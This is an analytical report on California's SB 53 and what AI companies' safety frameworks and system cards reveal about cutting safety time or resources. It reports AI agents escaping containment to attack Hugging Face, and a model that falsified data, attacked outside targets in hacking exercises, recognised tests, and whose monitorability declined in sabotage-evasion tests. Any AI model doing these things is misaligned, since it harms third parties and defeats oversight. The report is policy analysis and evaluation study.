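# California SB 53 filings as evidence of safety resource trade-offs at AI companies

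## What SB 53 requires and what a safety resource trade-off is

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) covers the AI models that take the most computing power to train. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Large AI developers must now publish a safety framework and a report with each new model. They must also report serious incidents to a state office and send it confidential summaries of certain risks. A reader may want to know whether these documents can show that a company cut safety work to save money or ship sooner.

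California's attorney general has already accused one company of something close to a safety resource trade-off. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a lawsuit against OpenAI (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The previous July, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) running on experimental OpenAI models had reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. In the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta blames a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and alleges that OpenAI continued its experiments despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

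These are allegations at the start of a case, and Bonta cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws on the first page. He writes that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with some public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and that "far more is required". Bonta is the only official who can sue under SB 53. If he could not work out from public material what had gone wrong inside OpenAI, ordinary readers will probably struggle to do so too.

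### The four currencies

A safety resource trade-off is a choice to give safety work less (or more) money, staff, computing power or time because of what it costs elsewhere. Safety work includes testing a model for dangerous abilities, building safeguards against misuse and watching what the model does once people use it. Four invented cases show the currencies:

- Money: a company declines to pay an outside laboratory to test whether its model helps novices work with pathogens, and spends the sum on a launch campaign.
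- Staff: six engineers who were building a monitor for AI agents move to a product team for three months.
- Computing power: the testers want to run each hacking task a hundred times, but the next model's training run has first claim on the chips, so they run each task ten times.
- Time: outside testers ask for three weeks with the finished model. The company will not move its launch date, and they get five days.

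The loss can be hard to see from outside the company. Suppose the model succeeds at one of the hacking tasks once in fifty tries on average. A hundred independent runs would have about an 87% chance of producing at least one success, while ten runs would have about an 18% chance. In either case, the company could truthfully report that it tested the model for hacking ability.

Whether a company has made a trade-off depends largely on its reasons. Dropping a test after finding a better one is not a trade-off, nor is failing to think of the test in the first place. Delaying a release by a month to finish testing is a trade-off in safety's favor. Evidence of a trade-off therefore has to address what the company gave up and why, as well as how much safety work it did.

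Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supported SB 53 in a letter that appears in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Anthropic wrote that without the law, competition might increasingly tempt the makers of powerful models to "dial back" their work on safety and disclosure. Anthropic had an interest in the bill because, by its own account, it would formalize what the company already did. The law would therefore require little change from it and would hold its rivals to the same rules. Still, the letter describes a safety resource trade-off fairly exactly, and it comes from a company that would face the choice.

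### Where the law came from

SB 53 is State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at an AI safety law. His first, SB 1047, was a much stronger bill that he carried in 2024. It would have required developers to have safety protocols, including a way to shut a model down completely, before they began training a large model. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk and required them to hire outside auditors. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, which the committee's analysis quotes at length, he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, did not consider how people would use them, and was not based on empirical analysis of what AI systems could do.

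Newsom then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to lead a working group. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the group's final report, came out in June 2025. It took no position on any bill and based its principles on the phrase "trust but verify". Under this approach, policymakers rely on developers' knowledge of their own technology, since nobody else knows as much about it, but outsiders check the developers' claims, helped by legal protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers.

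Bommasani and colleagues wanted the public to see the motives behind companies' key decisions, the evidence for them and "the cost and benefits" that result. Disclosing all that would reveal a company's trade-offs, but SB 53 has no equivalent requirement. They also wanted clarity about the "time and depth" of the access that outside testers get before a release, and about whether the company pays them. On outside testing, SB 53 requires large developers to summarize only "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

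Senator Scott Wiener drew on the report to expand SB 53, which had until then dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. His amendments turned voluntary commitments by companies such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic into legal duties, according to his July 9, 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. In early September, legislators amended the bill again, mostly to narrow it in response to opponents' objections. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and moved assessments of models in internal use out of public view. They also softened the penalties and the rule against false statements.

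The Senate gave its final approval on September 13 by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed the bill on September 29. In the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the working group's three leaders welcomed the act, saying it "moves us towards" transparency and "trust but verify". The act seems to go only part of the way because, with the audits removed, it requires companies to disclose a good deal but gives outsiders few ways to check what they disclose.

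### Who and what the law covers

The definitions below follow the text of the act in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws. A frontier model is a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has begun to. A large frontier developer is one whose corporate group had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

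Only large frontier developers face the heavier duties. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to the revenue threshold, arguing that a small company can also build a dangerous model, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. The working group had also cautioned against thresholds of this kind. The threshold makes trade-offs harder to find, because a start-up with little revenue may have the least to spend on safety and is also required to disclose the least.

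The computing threshold creates a different difficulty, because SB 53 does not require developers to publish how much computing power they used to train a model. If a company releases a model without the report SB 53 requires for frontier models, an outsider may be unable to tell whether the company broke the law or the model fell below the threshold. The legislature seems to have foreseen this problem. From January 2027, the California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions, and it must consider, among other factors, whether people outside a company can verify who is covered.

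SB 53 is also limited to catastrophic risk, which has a narrow meaning. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also be of a listed kind. The model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
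- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A risk has to meet both conditions, the scale of harm and the kind of incident. The summary in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* puts them in one list of alternatives, which makes the law look much broader than it is.

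SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is already publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage.

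Much of what companies call safety work therefore falls outside SB 53. A developer could close a team that studies how chatbots affect teenagers, purely to save money, without having to mention it in an SB 53 document.

### The four documents

SB 53 creates four kinds of document. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives the confidential ones.

| Document | Who must produce it | When | Who can read it |
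|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework: how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk, under ten headings | Large frontier developers | At all times, with a review at least once a year; any material change, with reasons, goes online within 30 days | Anyone, on the company's website |
| Transparency report: basic facts about a model and, from large developers, summaries of risk assessments and their results | All frontier developers | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Anyone, on the company's website |
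| Internal-use summary: a digest of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets and communicates to Cal OES | Cal OES staff with a specific need to know |
| Critical safety incident report: an account of any of four kinds of event | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery; if death or serious injury is imminent, the company must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours | Cal OES, which may pass it to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies |

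"Filing" is a loose term for all four documents, because companies post the first two on their own websites and do not submit them to the state. A company may also include its transparency report in a system card, the longer document in which developers describe a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Only the internal-use summaries and incident reports go to a government office, Cal OES, and the public cannot read them because both are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, Cal OES will give the governor and the legislature a yearly report on incidents, with the details anonymized and combined.

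Companies have wide freedom over what they disclose. The Assembly committee observed that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risk. Companies may also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the two public documents, as long as they describe and justify each redaction where they safely can.

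### When a document counts as evidence

Companies choose much of the wording in these documents, so many sentences would appear whatever the company had decided about safety. A document is evidence of a trade-off only if it would probably say something different had the company made a different choice.

This test is an application of Bayes' rule. Let D be the wording of a document, P(D | cut) the probability of that wording if the company cut safety work to save money or time, and P(D | no cut) its probability if the company did not. A reader should multiply their prior odds that the company made the cut by P(D | cut) / P(D | no cut). If this ratio is 1, the odds stay the same.

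Suppose a reader starts with even odds that a company shortened its testing to keep a launch date. The company's framework promises to use outside testers "where appropriate". Nearly every company would write that, whether or not it had shortened its testing, so the odds stay even. The company then discloses in its transparency report that outside testers had five days with an early version of the model. If 60% of companies that had shortened their testing would disclose this, and 15% of those that had not, the disclosure is four times as likely from a company that shortened its testing. The odds rise to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. The percentages are made up, and a careful reader might choose a lower ratio, since five days may have been all the testers needed. The disclosure is still better evidence than the promise, because it depends on what the company did.

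The same test applies to omissions. SB 53 does not require a company to publish how long it spent on testing, so careful and hurried companies may both leave the figure out, and its absence reveals little. Omitting it would be suspicious if the law required it.

Whether a filing shows a trade-off can also depend on who is reading it. A summary of risks from a company's internal use of its models might clearly show a Cal OES official that the company had delayed a safeguard to save computing power, but the public would learn nothing from it.

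## Published safety frameworks

AI developers were publishing safety frameworks for more than two years before California required them. METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic released the first version of its policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such a policy, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. California's legislators acknowledged the practice in the findings of SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, but said that not every developer's reporting was consistent and sufficient. They required large frontier developers to have a framework and let each company write its own.

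Other states have taken a similar route. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the state bills that became law as mostly modest and similar to what the industry was already doing.

### Ten topics and no minimum

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large frontier developer must describe how it "approaches" ten things:

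1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework
2. setting thresholds for abilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and testing whether a model has reached them
3. applying safeguards in light of those tests
4. reviewing the tests and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house
5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
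6. updating the framework, including what triggers an update and when a modified model needs a new transparency report
7. protecting unreleased model weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) from theft and tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. setting up internal governance to make sure the company carries out these processes
10. managing catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

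Because the law requires a company only to describe its "approaches", the company has to explain how it sets its danger thresholds but can set them wherever it likes. It also has to cover outside testing, but according to CSIS the final act leaves such testing optional, whereas Illinois has since made it mandatory. A Californian developer could probably meet the requirement by writing that it rarely uses outside testers. It could also describe its internal governance at length without naming anyone who can stop a release. The list of required topics does not include money, staff numbers, computing power or testing time.

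The act does, however, require developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish the framework, so a voluntary promise becomes a legal duty once a company includes it. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, as saying, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." His group alleges that OpenAI broke its own commitment to assign risk tiers to new models.

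This arrangement rewards vague drafting. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", a statement it can hardly breach. OpenAI also commits to reassess the framework at least every 12 months, which it could breach by missing the date. Its commitment not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels falls between these two in how easily it could be breached, because OpenAI decides what is acceptable and describes its decision about whether a model has crossed a danger threshold as partly a "holistic judgment".

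### Reviewing, changing and redacting a framework

Developers must review their frameworks every year but only have to update them "as appropriate", so a review can end with no change. The duty to publish and justify a material modification within 30 days is more useful to an outsider, because the law does not otherwise require a company to explain a choice about its safety rules.

The act does not define a material modification or set any standard for the justification, and "to stay competitive" might well be enough. It also does not settle whether a company can act on a change before publishing it. Suppose a framework gives outside testers three weeks with every new model. On March 1 the company cuts this to one week, and on March 10 it releases a model under the shorter rule. The company could argue that it has until March 31 to tell the public. A regulator could reply that the company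 had to comply with the version on its website until it published the new one.

A company may redact its framework to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years. The public has no right under this section to see the retained copy, though an investigator might later ask for it.

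Redaction probably conceals few trade-offs, because a company that wants to keep its safety budget private can leave it out of the framework. The company does not have to mark the omission, explain it or retain any record of it.

### Two documents, one of them binding

OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a voluntary safety policy alongside the framework they wrote for the law. OpenAI's voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets out how the company handles what it considers the most serious risks. OpenAI added the Frontier Governance Framework on May 28, 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the new document applies the relevant parts to specific legal obligations. It did not say which document, if any, had served as its SB 53 framework before then.

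Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, becoming the first major AI company to set out how it plans to comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Anthropic wrote that this document would be its SB 53 framework, while its older Responsible Scaling Policy "will remain our voluntary safety policy".

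SB 53 binds OpenAI to its Frontier Governance Framework and Anthropic to its Frontier Compliance Framework, at least as the companies have divided their safety policies. The act seems to allow this division, since it requires each developer to write a framework but does not define every safety policy as one.

However, both voluntary policies arguably qualify as frontier AI frameworks, because the act defines such a framework by its contents: documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". In a footnote to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as threats to human existence, and addresses the statutory term in "separate compliance frameworks". OpenAI likewise notes that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. But OpenAI's position is less clear,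 because it also writes that its two documents "together" describe its practices, and it refers readers to an appendix of the voluntary one for details of who governs deployment. A regulator could argue that this reference makes the appendix part of the binding framework.

Companies have a legitimate reason to keep a voluntary safety document separate from the framework that SB 53 requires. If every ambition became a legal duty, cautious lawyers would remove the ambitious parts, and the public would learn less about what companies hope to do. But the separation also lets a company put its most demanding commitments in the voluntary document and later drop them without having to justify the change under SB 53. The company still couldn't make materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, because that rule also applies outside the framework.

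### Resources, rivals and the power to delay

Readers cannot work out how much OpenAI or Anthropic spends on safety from OpenAI's binding framework or the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated July 2026. The table compares these documents with the June 2026 framework of xAI (2026), which makes the Grok models. The entries for Anthropic come from its voluntary policy, and those for xAI come from the sections of its framework on assessing risks, reducing them and reporting incidents.

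| | OpenAI (binding) | Anthropic (voluntary) | xAI (binding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and funding | No staff numbers or budgets; its security program aims to "allocate resources effectively" | A senior official oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources", with no amount attached | None |
| Computing power for safety work | None | No current figure in its rules on risk reports and governance | None |
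| Time for testing | None | A risk report every 3–6 months; outside reviewers have 30 days to comment when a review takes place | A full risk assessment "at least once a year", with no set length |
| Competitors' conduct | None | Some commitments to delay depend on what rivals do | None |
| Who can delay a release | No person or body named | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make "the ultimate determination" | Evaluations are "a precondition for release"; no decision-maker named |

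Anthropic is the most forthcoming of the three. It says it publishes safety goals partly to create pressure for work that is hard to prioritize and resource, and that can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Anthropic thus directly admits that safety work competes with the rest of its business, but it does not identify any occasion when safety work lost out to other priorities.

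Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the policy and approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models. The role could protect safety work from commercial pressure, but the officer shares the final decision with the chief executive, who also has commercial responsibilities. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risks other companies already create, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report as well.

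Under its framework, OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update the risk report for its most capable models, but it will not consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. This may be sensible, since the new model will need its own report, but it also means that a planned release can exempt OpenAI from updating its report on a model people are already using.

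xAI's explanation of how it decides whether a remaining risk is acceptable includes two consecutive sentences that match OpenAI's word for word. Both companies write that their consideration of such risk "takes account of the scale and probability of harm", and both then refer to reviewing "risk tiers". OpenAI describes its tiers in detail, but xAI does not define any in its sections on identifying, analyzing and accepting risk. xAI may have borrowed the language, since its framework took effect about a month after OpenAI published its own, although both companies could have used a common source. In either case, the shared sentences fit both companies equally well, so they are almost no evidence of the choices either one made.

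Google's framework is harder to place in this comparison. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, listed version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and version 1.1 of Meta's in its *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (November 2025). Both versions predate the signing of SB 53. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks, but that these had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and "clear decision authority". This finding is about the group, so it does not establish that Google's framework has any particular one of these gaps.

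### What changes between versions reveal

Revisions are the best evidence of trade-offs that published frameworks offer. Comparing two versions shows what a company decided to change and when, and the company often has to explain why. A single version mostly shows how the company wants to present itself.

Anthropic's records contain a clear early example of a trade-off, from October 2024. The company's first policy required a round of safety evaluations every three months. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in its public log of changes that it had finished its latest round three days late, and that the extra days had helped staff get better performance out of the models under test. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation" (elicitation means drawing out the most a model can do). Anthropic gave up frequency for more thorough testing, so both sides of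 the trade-off were safety work. The company also described the drawbacks of each, which SB 53 does not require any framework to do.

The same revision removed the use of 1% of compute for elicitation from the policy's testing method. Anthropic replaced this and other specifics with a general requirement to match the effort a real adversary might make, explaining that specific methods can become outdated. The new requirement might have led Anthropic to use more or less than 1%, but outsiders lost a figure they could have asked about.

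xAI has also moved away from numbers, and this time in a document that SB 53 binds. In its framework of December 2025, xAI (2025) set two limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal test about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate had to stay below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares what a model answers when asked neutrally with what it answers under pressure to lie. In the June 2026 version, the section on whether a risk is acceptable has neither limit. It refers instead to risk tiers and "appropriate safety margins".

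The old limits were lenient, since a model could have lied in 49% of the MASK cases and still qualified. But an outsider who knew the score could have checked whether it met the limit, which isn't possible with "appropriate" margins. If xAI dropped the limits altogether, that looks like a material modification, and the company would have had to publish a justification within 30 days. Its general remark that it may change its approach with experience would hardly explain why it removed these two numbers.

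In December, xAI relied on its models' basic training to refuse criminal requests to prevent their use in cyberattacks. By June, it was treating such attacks as a core risk and also using filters and monitoring. The revision therefore does not necessarily mean that xAI cut safety work, as the company may have spent more on safety while making its release rule harder to check.

### Anthropic's February 2026 change

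The revision that attracted the most attention concerned whether Anthropic would stop work on a model when its safeguards were not ready. Until February 2026, the company had promised to do so regardless of what its rivals did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until the company had safeguards strong enough to keep the risk at an acceptable level. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original wording was that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrew its ability to follow its safety procedures.

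Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic plans to keep its protections against the misuse of its models for known chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as before. The stricter standards for more capable models became recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

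In place of the general promise to pause, an appendix now lists what Anthropic will do in three situations:

- If it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
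- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind, it will delay as needed until it matches their level of safety.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

In version 3.0, "highly capable" meant roughly that a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The appendix does not require a delay for models below that level.

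If Anthropic has a highly capable model and a rival with weak safeguards is a month behind, the appendix does not require Anthropic to delay, because it does not have a clear lead and not every competitor is safe. Yet the commercial pressure to release would be greatest in this situation, and the old promise would have cost the company most. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, and in the July version it states that it "would strongly consider" doing so.

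Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research, which could make the world less safe. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

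Anthropic was blunter with the press. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to *Business Insider*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive who told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also noted that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

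Anthropic's change comes close to a documented safety resource trade-off. The company dropped a commitment to pause for safety work and said it did so because pausing might cause it to fall behind. Anthropic says it had not yet faced that choice, so the change does not show that any particular model received less testing. It also argues that pausing could itself reduce safety, since a company that falls behind has less influence. If that is right, the choice was between two ways of reducing risk. But the argument also protects Anthropic's revenue, and the policy does not show which motive mattered more.

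In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi wrote that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believed it had broken its commitments. He wrote that many now expected some effort on safety but "nothing that would much interfere with business plans". He also asked why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. The Future of Life Institute later advised Anthropic to reverse the change.

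In Anthropic's defense, if the company would not have paused while a reckless rival caught up, the old promise misled anyone who relied on it, and the new text describes more accurately what the company will do. But accepting this defense also means accepting the critics' main point, that the promise was weakest in the case where it mattered most.

The 30-day duty to publish and justify changes probably did not apply to the rewrite of the Responsible Scaling Policy, because it covers the frontier AI framework and Anthropic had designated its compliance framework as that document two months earlier. The duty would apply if a court treated the Responsible Scaling Policy as a framework because of its content. It would also have applied if the compliance framework had repeated the promise to pause, since Anthropic would then have had to amend that document too. In either case, Anthropic would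 have had little trouble complying, because it published the new policy and its reasons on the day the policy took effect, along with a separate post about the rewrite (Anthropic, 2026).

In December 2025, explaining its support for SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the law ensures such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" as models improve or competition intensifies. Anthropic was public about its own change in February, but it made that change in the voluntary document, where by its reading the law did not require it to give reasons.

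## Reports published with each model release

A transparency report covers a single model and work the company has already done, while a framework describes what the company intends to do with all its frontier models. The report should therefore be better evidence of how much time and effort went into safety.

### What a company must publish

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish seven things: its website, a way for people to contact it, the model's release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. A small company could fit all of this into one paragraph, and none of it has to mention safety tests.

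Under the text of the act in AGORA, large frontier developers must add summaries of four more things:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that the company carried out under its framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- the other steps the company took to meet its framework's requirements for this model

The release date is the only date on either list, and neither list covers tests that the company considered and dropped. The company's framework entirely determines what it reports under the last item. A company that has promised three weeks of outside testing for each model should mention that testing in its report, but one that has made no specific promises has little to report under this item.

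A company can use its system card as the report instead of writing a separate document. But a reader of a very long card may not know which passages the law required and which the company volunteered.

The duty to publish a report begins when a company makes the model available to others. Use by the company's own staff does not count, nor does giving outsiders access mainly for evaluation. A company could therefore rely on a model internally for months before it had to publish a report.

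### Publication on launch day

The company may publish its report when it releases the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary of the model's risks and safeguards, begins by announcing that the model is being released "today", and the full system card has the same date.

When a company publishes its report with the model, outsiders have no time to respond before the release. The Midas Project, which has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, is probably among the most attentive readers of these reports. *Fortune* reported its complaint about one OpenAI model five days after the release, and its complaint about Astra eleven days after. California officials do not get an advance copy under SB 53 either. In *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices*, the law firm Davis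 Wright Tremaine contrasts this public disclosure with the European Union's AI Act, which has developers disclose similar information directly to regulators.

Companies have an ordinary reason to wait until launch day to publish the report, since publishing earlier would reveal an unreleased product to competitors. But this timing makes the report useful mainly for judging a release after it happens.

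OpenAI also kept editing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). According to the card's change log, the company revised the section on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) on September 9. It expanded on the limits of its tests, adding that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It also removed a chart "to reduce confusion". On September 22 it corrected health benchmark scores that a misconfigured test had produced.

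The summary at the top of the card now has a sentence directing readers to the limitations caused by "evaluation awareness", which means that a model may behave differently because it recognizes a test. The launch-day overview repeats most of the summary but lacks this sentence. People who read about Astra on September 3 probably got a somewhat more confident account than those who did so a week later. OpenAI's staff could have made the edits because they had run out of time to finish the text before launch, or because outsiders had asked good questions. The edits are weak evidence of whether the tests were thorough. They would have been much harder to find without a change log, which SB 53 does not require.

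### Signs of time and effort in the Astra card

Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its voluntary Preparedness Framework. OpenAI concluded that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. This release probably had the strongest case for extra testing time.

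Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception and sabotage, had a near-final version of Astra for three days. On two of those days it could also read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. OpenAI reports that Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehavior it found to be substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way, because of the "limited evaluation window" and Astra's frequent awareness of being tested. Since Apollo itself thought the short window limited its conclusions, it would be hard for OpenAI to argue that the testers needed no more time.

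Apollo evidently had plenty of computing power but too few days. It had high-throughput access and ran one simulated research task 30,000 times. Astra falsified data in 17 of the 10,000 ordinary runs, and in none of the 20,000 where the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. At the rate of 17 in 10,000, a hundred ordinary runs would have had only about a 16% chance of catching the behavior even once. More days would have allowed Apollo to design further tests and read more of the results, but might not have solved evaluation awareness. In about half the samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned that it was being tested.

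OpenAI does not explain why Apollo had three days to test the model. A fixed launch date could explain it, but so could Apollo's own schedule or a near-final version that was ready only at the end. The disclosure is some evidence that OpenAI put its schedule ahead of the testing, but it is far from conclusive.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also had limited time to study Astra's monitorability, or how well people and automated monitors can detect misbehavior from what the model writes and does. OpenAI's tests had found a "substantial decrease" in how much Astra's chain of thought revealed. The institute ran four tests in which the model did not act as an agent, but could not complete the tests in which it did. It noted that the limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. It therefore made no claim about whether Astra could escape monitoring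 in practice.

OpenAI had tested this itself, including by telling Astra to sabotage a copy of OpenAI's internal services while hiding the sabotage from monitors. But it released the model before an independent tester could finish checking a weakness that the company already knew about. It justified the release by pointing to other tests in which Astra respected restrictions more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also wrote that, without new ways to show that a model is aligned, it would not accept further losses of monitorability "beyond a limit", which it did not specify.

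OpenAI also released Astra before the institute had finished studying the model's attacks on outside targets in simulated hacking exercises. Astra took malicious actions against such targets in 60 of 499 exercises where the instructions did not address internet access, and in 2 of 500 where they ruled it out more explicitly. The institute was still running experiments to find out whether Astra attacked because it had worked out that the targets were fake, which matters a good deal for judging how the model would behave on a real network.

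The card has less information about how much time other outside testers had. Irregular tested Astra's hacking abilities and SecureBio tested its knowledge of biology, but OpenAI describes their findings without saying how long they had access. It does report that Astra took 29 hours to break into a version of a browser that turned out to lack some security protections, and another 12 hours to break into the official release. Those figures measure the model's capability, not how long people had to study it.

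Readers can still estimate when some of the testing happened. One of OpenAI's hacking tests used software flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, so at least part of it took place within about five weeks of the release. OpenAI created another test after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, to check whether Astra would attack tempting targets outside its assigned task. The company must have designed, built and run this test in about two months at most, which suggests that it moved staff onto a new safety problem quickly. OpenAI acknowledges that the test covers only two planted targets in unusually hard exercises.

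OpenAI shortened at least one test, PostTrainBench, which measures whether a model can carry out AI research by improving a smaller model. OpenAI used a "Lite" version with a time limit of five hours instead of ten and only 12 of the full suite's combinations of model and task. A model with less time will probably score lower, so the short version could understate what Astra can do. But OpenAI had already adopted this set of tests for GPT-5.6 Sol, so Astra's launch date is unlikely to be the reason. The shorter version presumably saves computing power at every release. That may be sensible if the saved computing power goes to better tests, but it is unclear from the card whether it did.

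In some trade-offs, OpenAI gave up computing power and time for safety. It added a monitor for misaligned behavior to all of Astra's external use that involves tools, "with significant compute cost". Inside the company, it paused work that did not meet its new safeguards and restricted the model for an initial period before letting more staff use it for coding. OpenAI did not publish how much computing power or time it gave up, and it had a strong reason to advertise such sacrifices two months after its models had attacked another company. Still, the claim that it paused work is specific enough for an investigator to check.

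### Hours and known gaps in the GPT-5.3-Codex card

OpenAI's earlier *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives more figures. It covers a model for writing software that OpenAI released on February 5, 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. This was the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity, the level below "Critical". The card reports that testers spent 3,526 hours attacking an automated monitor meant to block dangerous hacking requests, which is about eight weeks of full-time work for eleven people.

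The testers worked between December and January with earlier models, beginning with GPT-5.2 Thinking and ending with GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI argued that using the new model would probably not have changed the results much. This is plausible, because the testers were attacking the monitor more than the model behind it. But OpenAI changed the monitor's settings and the underlying rules during the campaign, so not all of the testing hours apply to the system it released.

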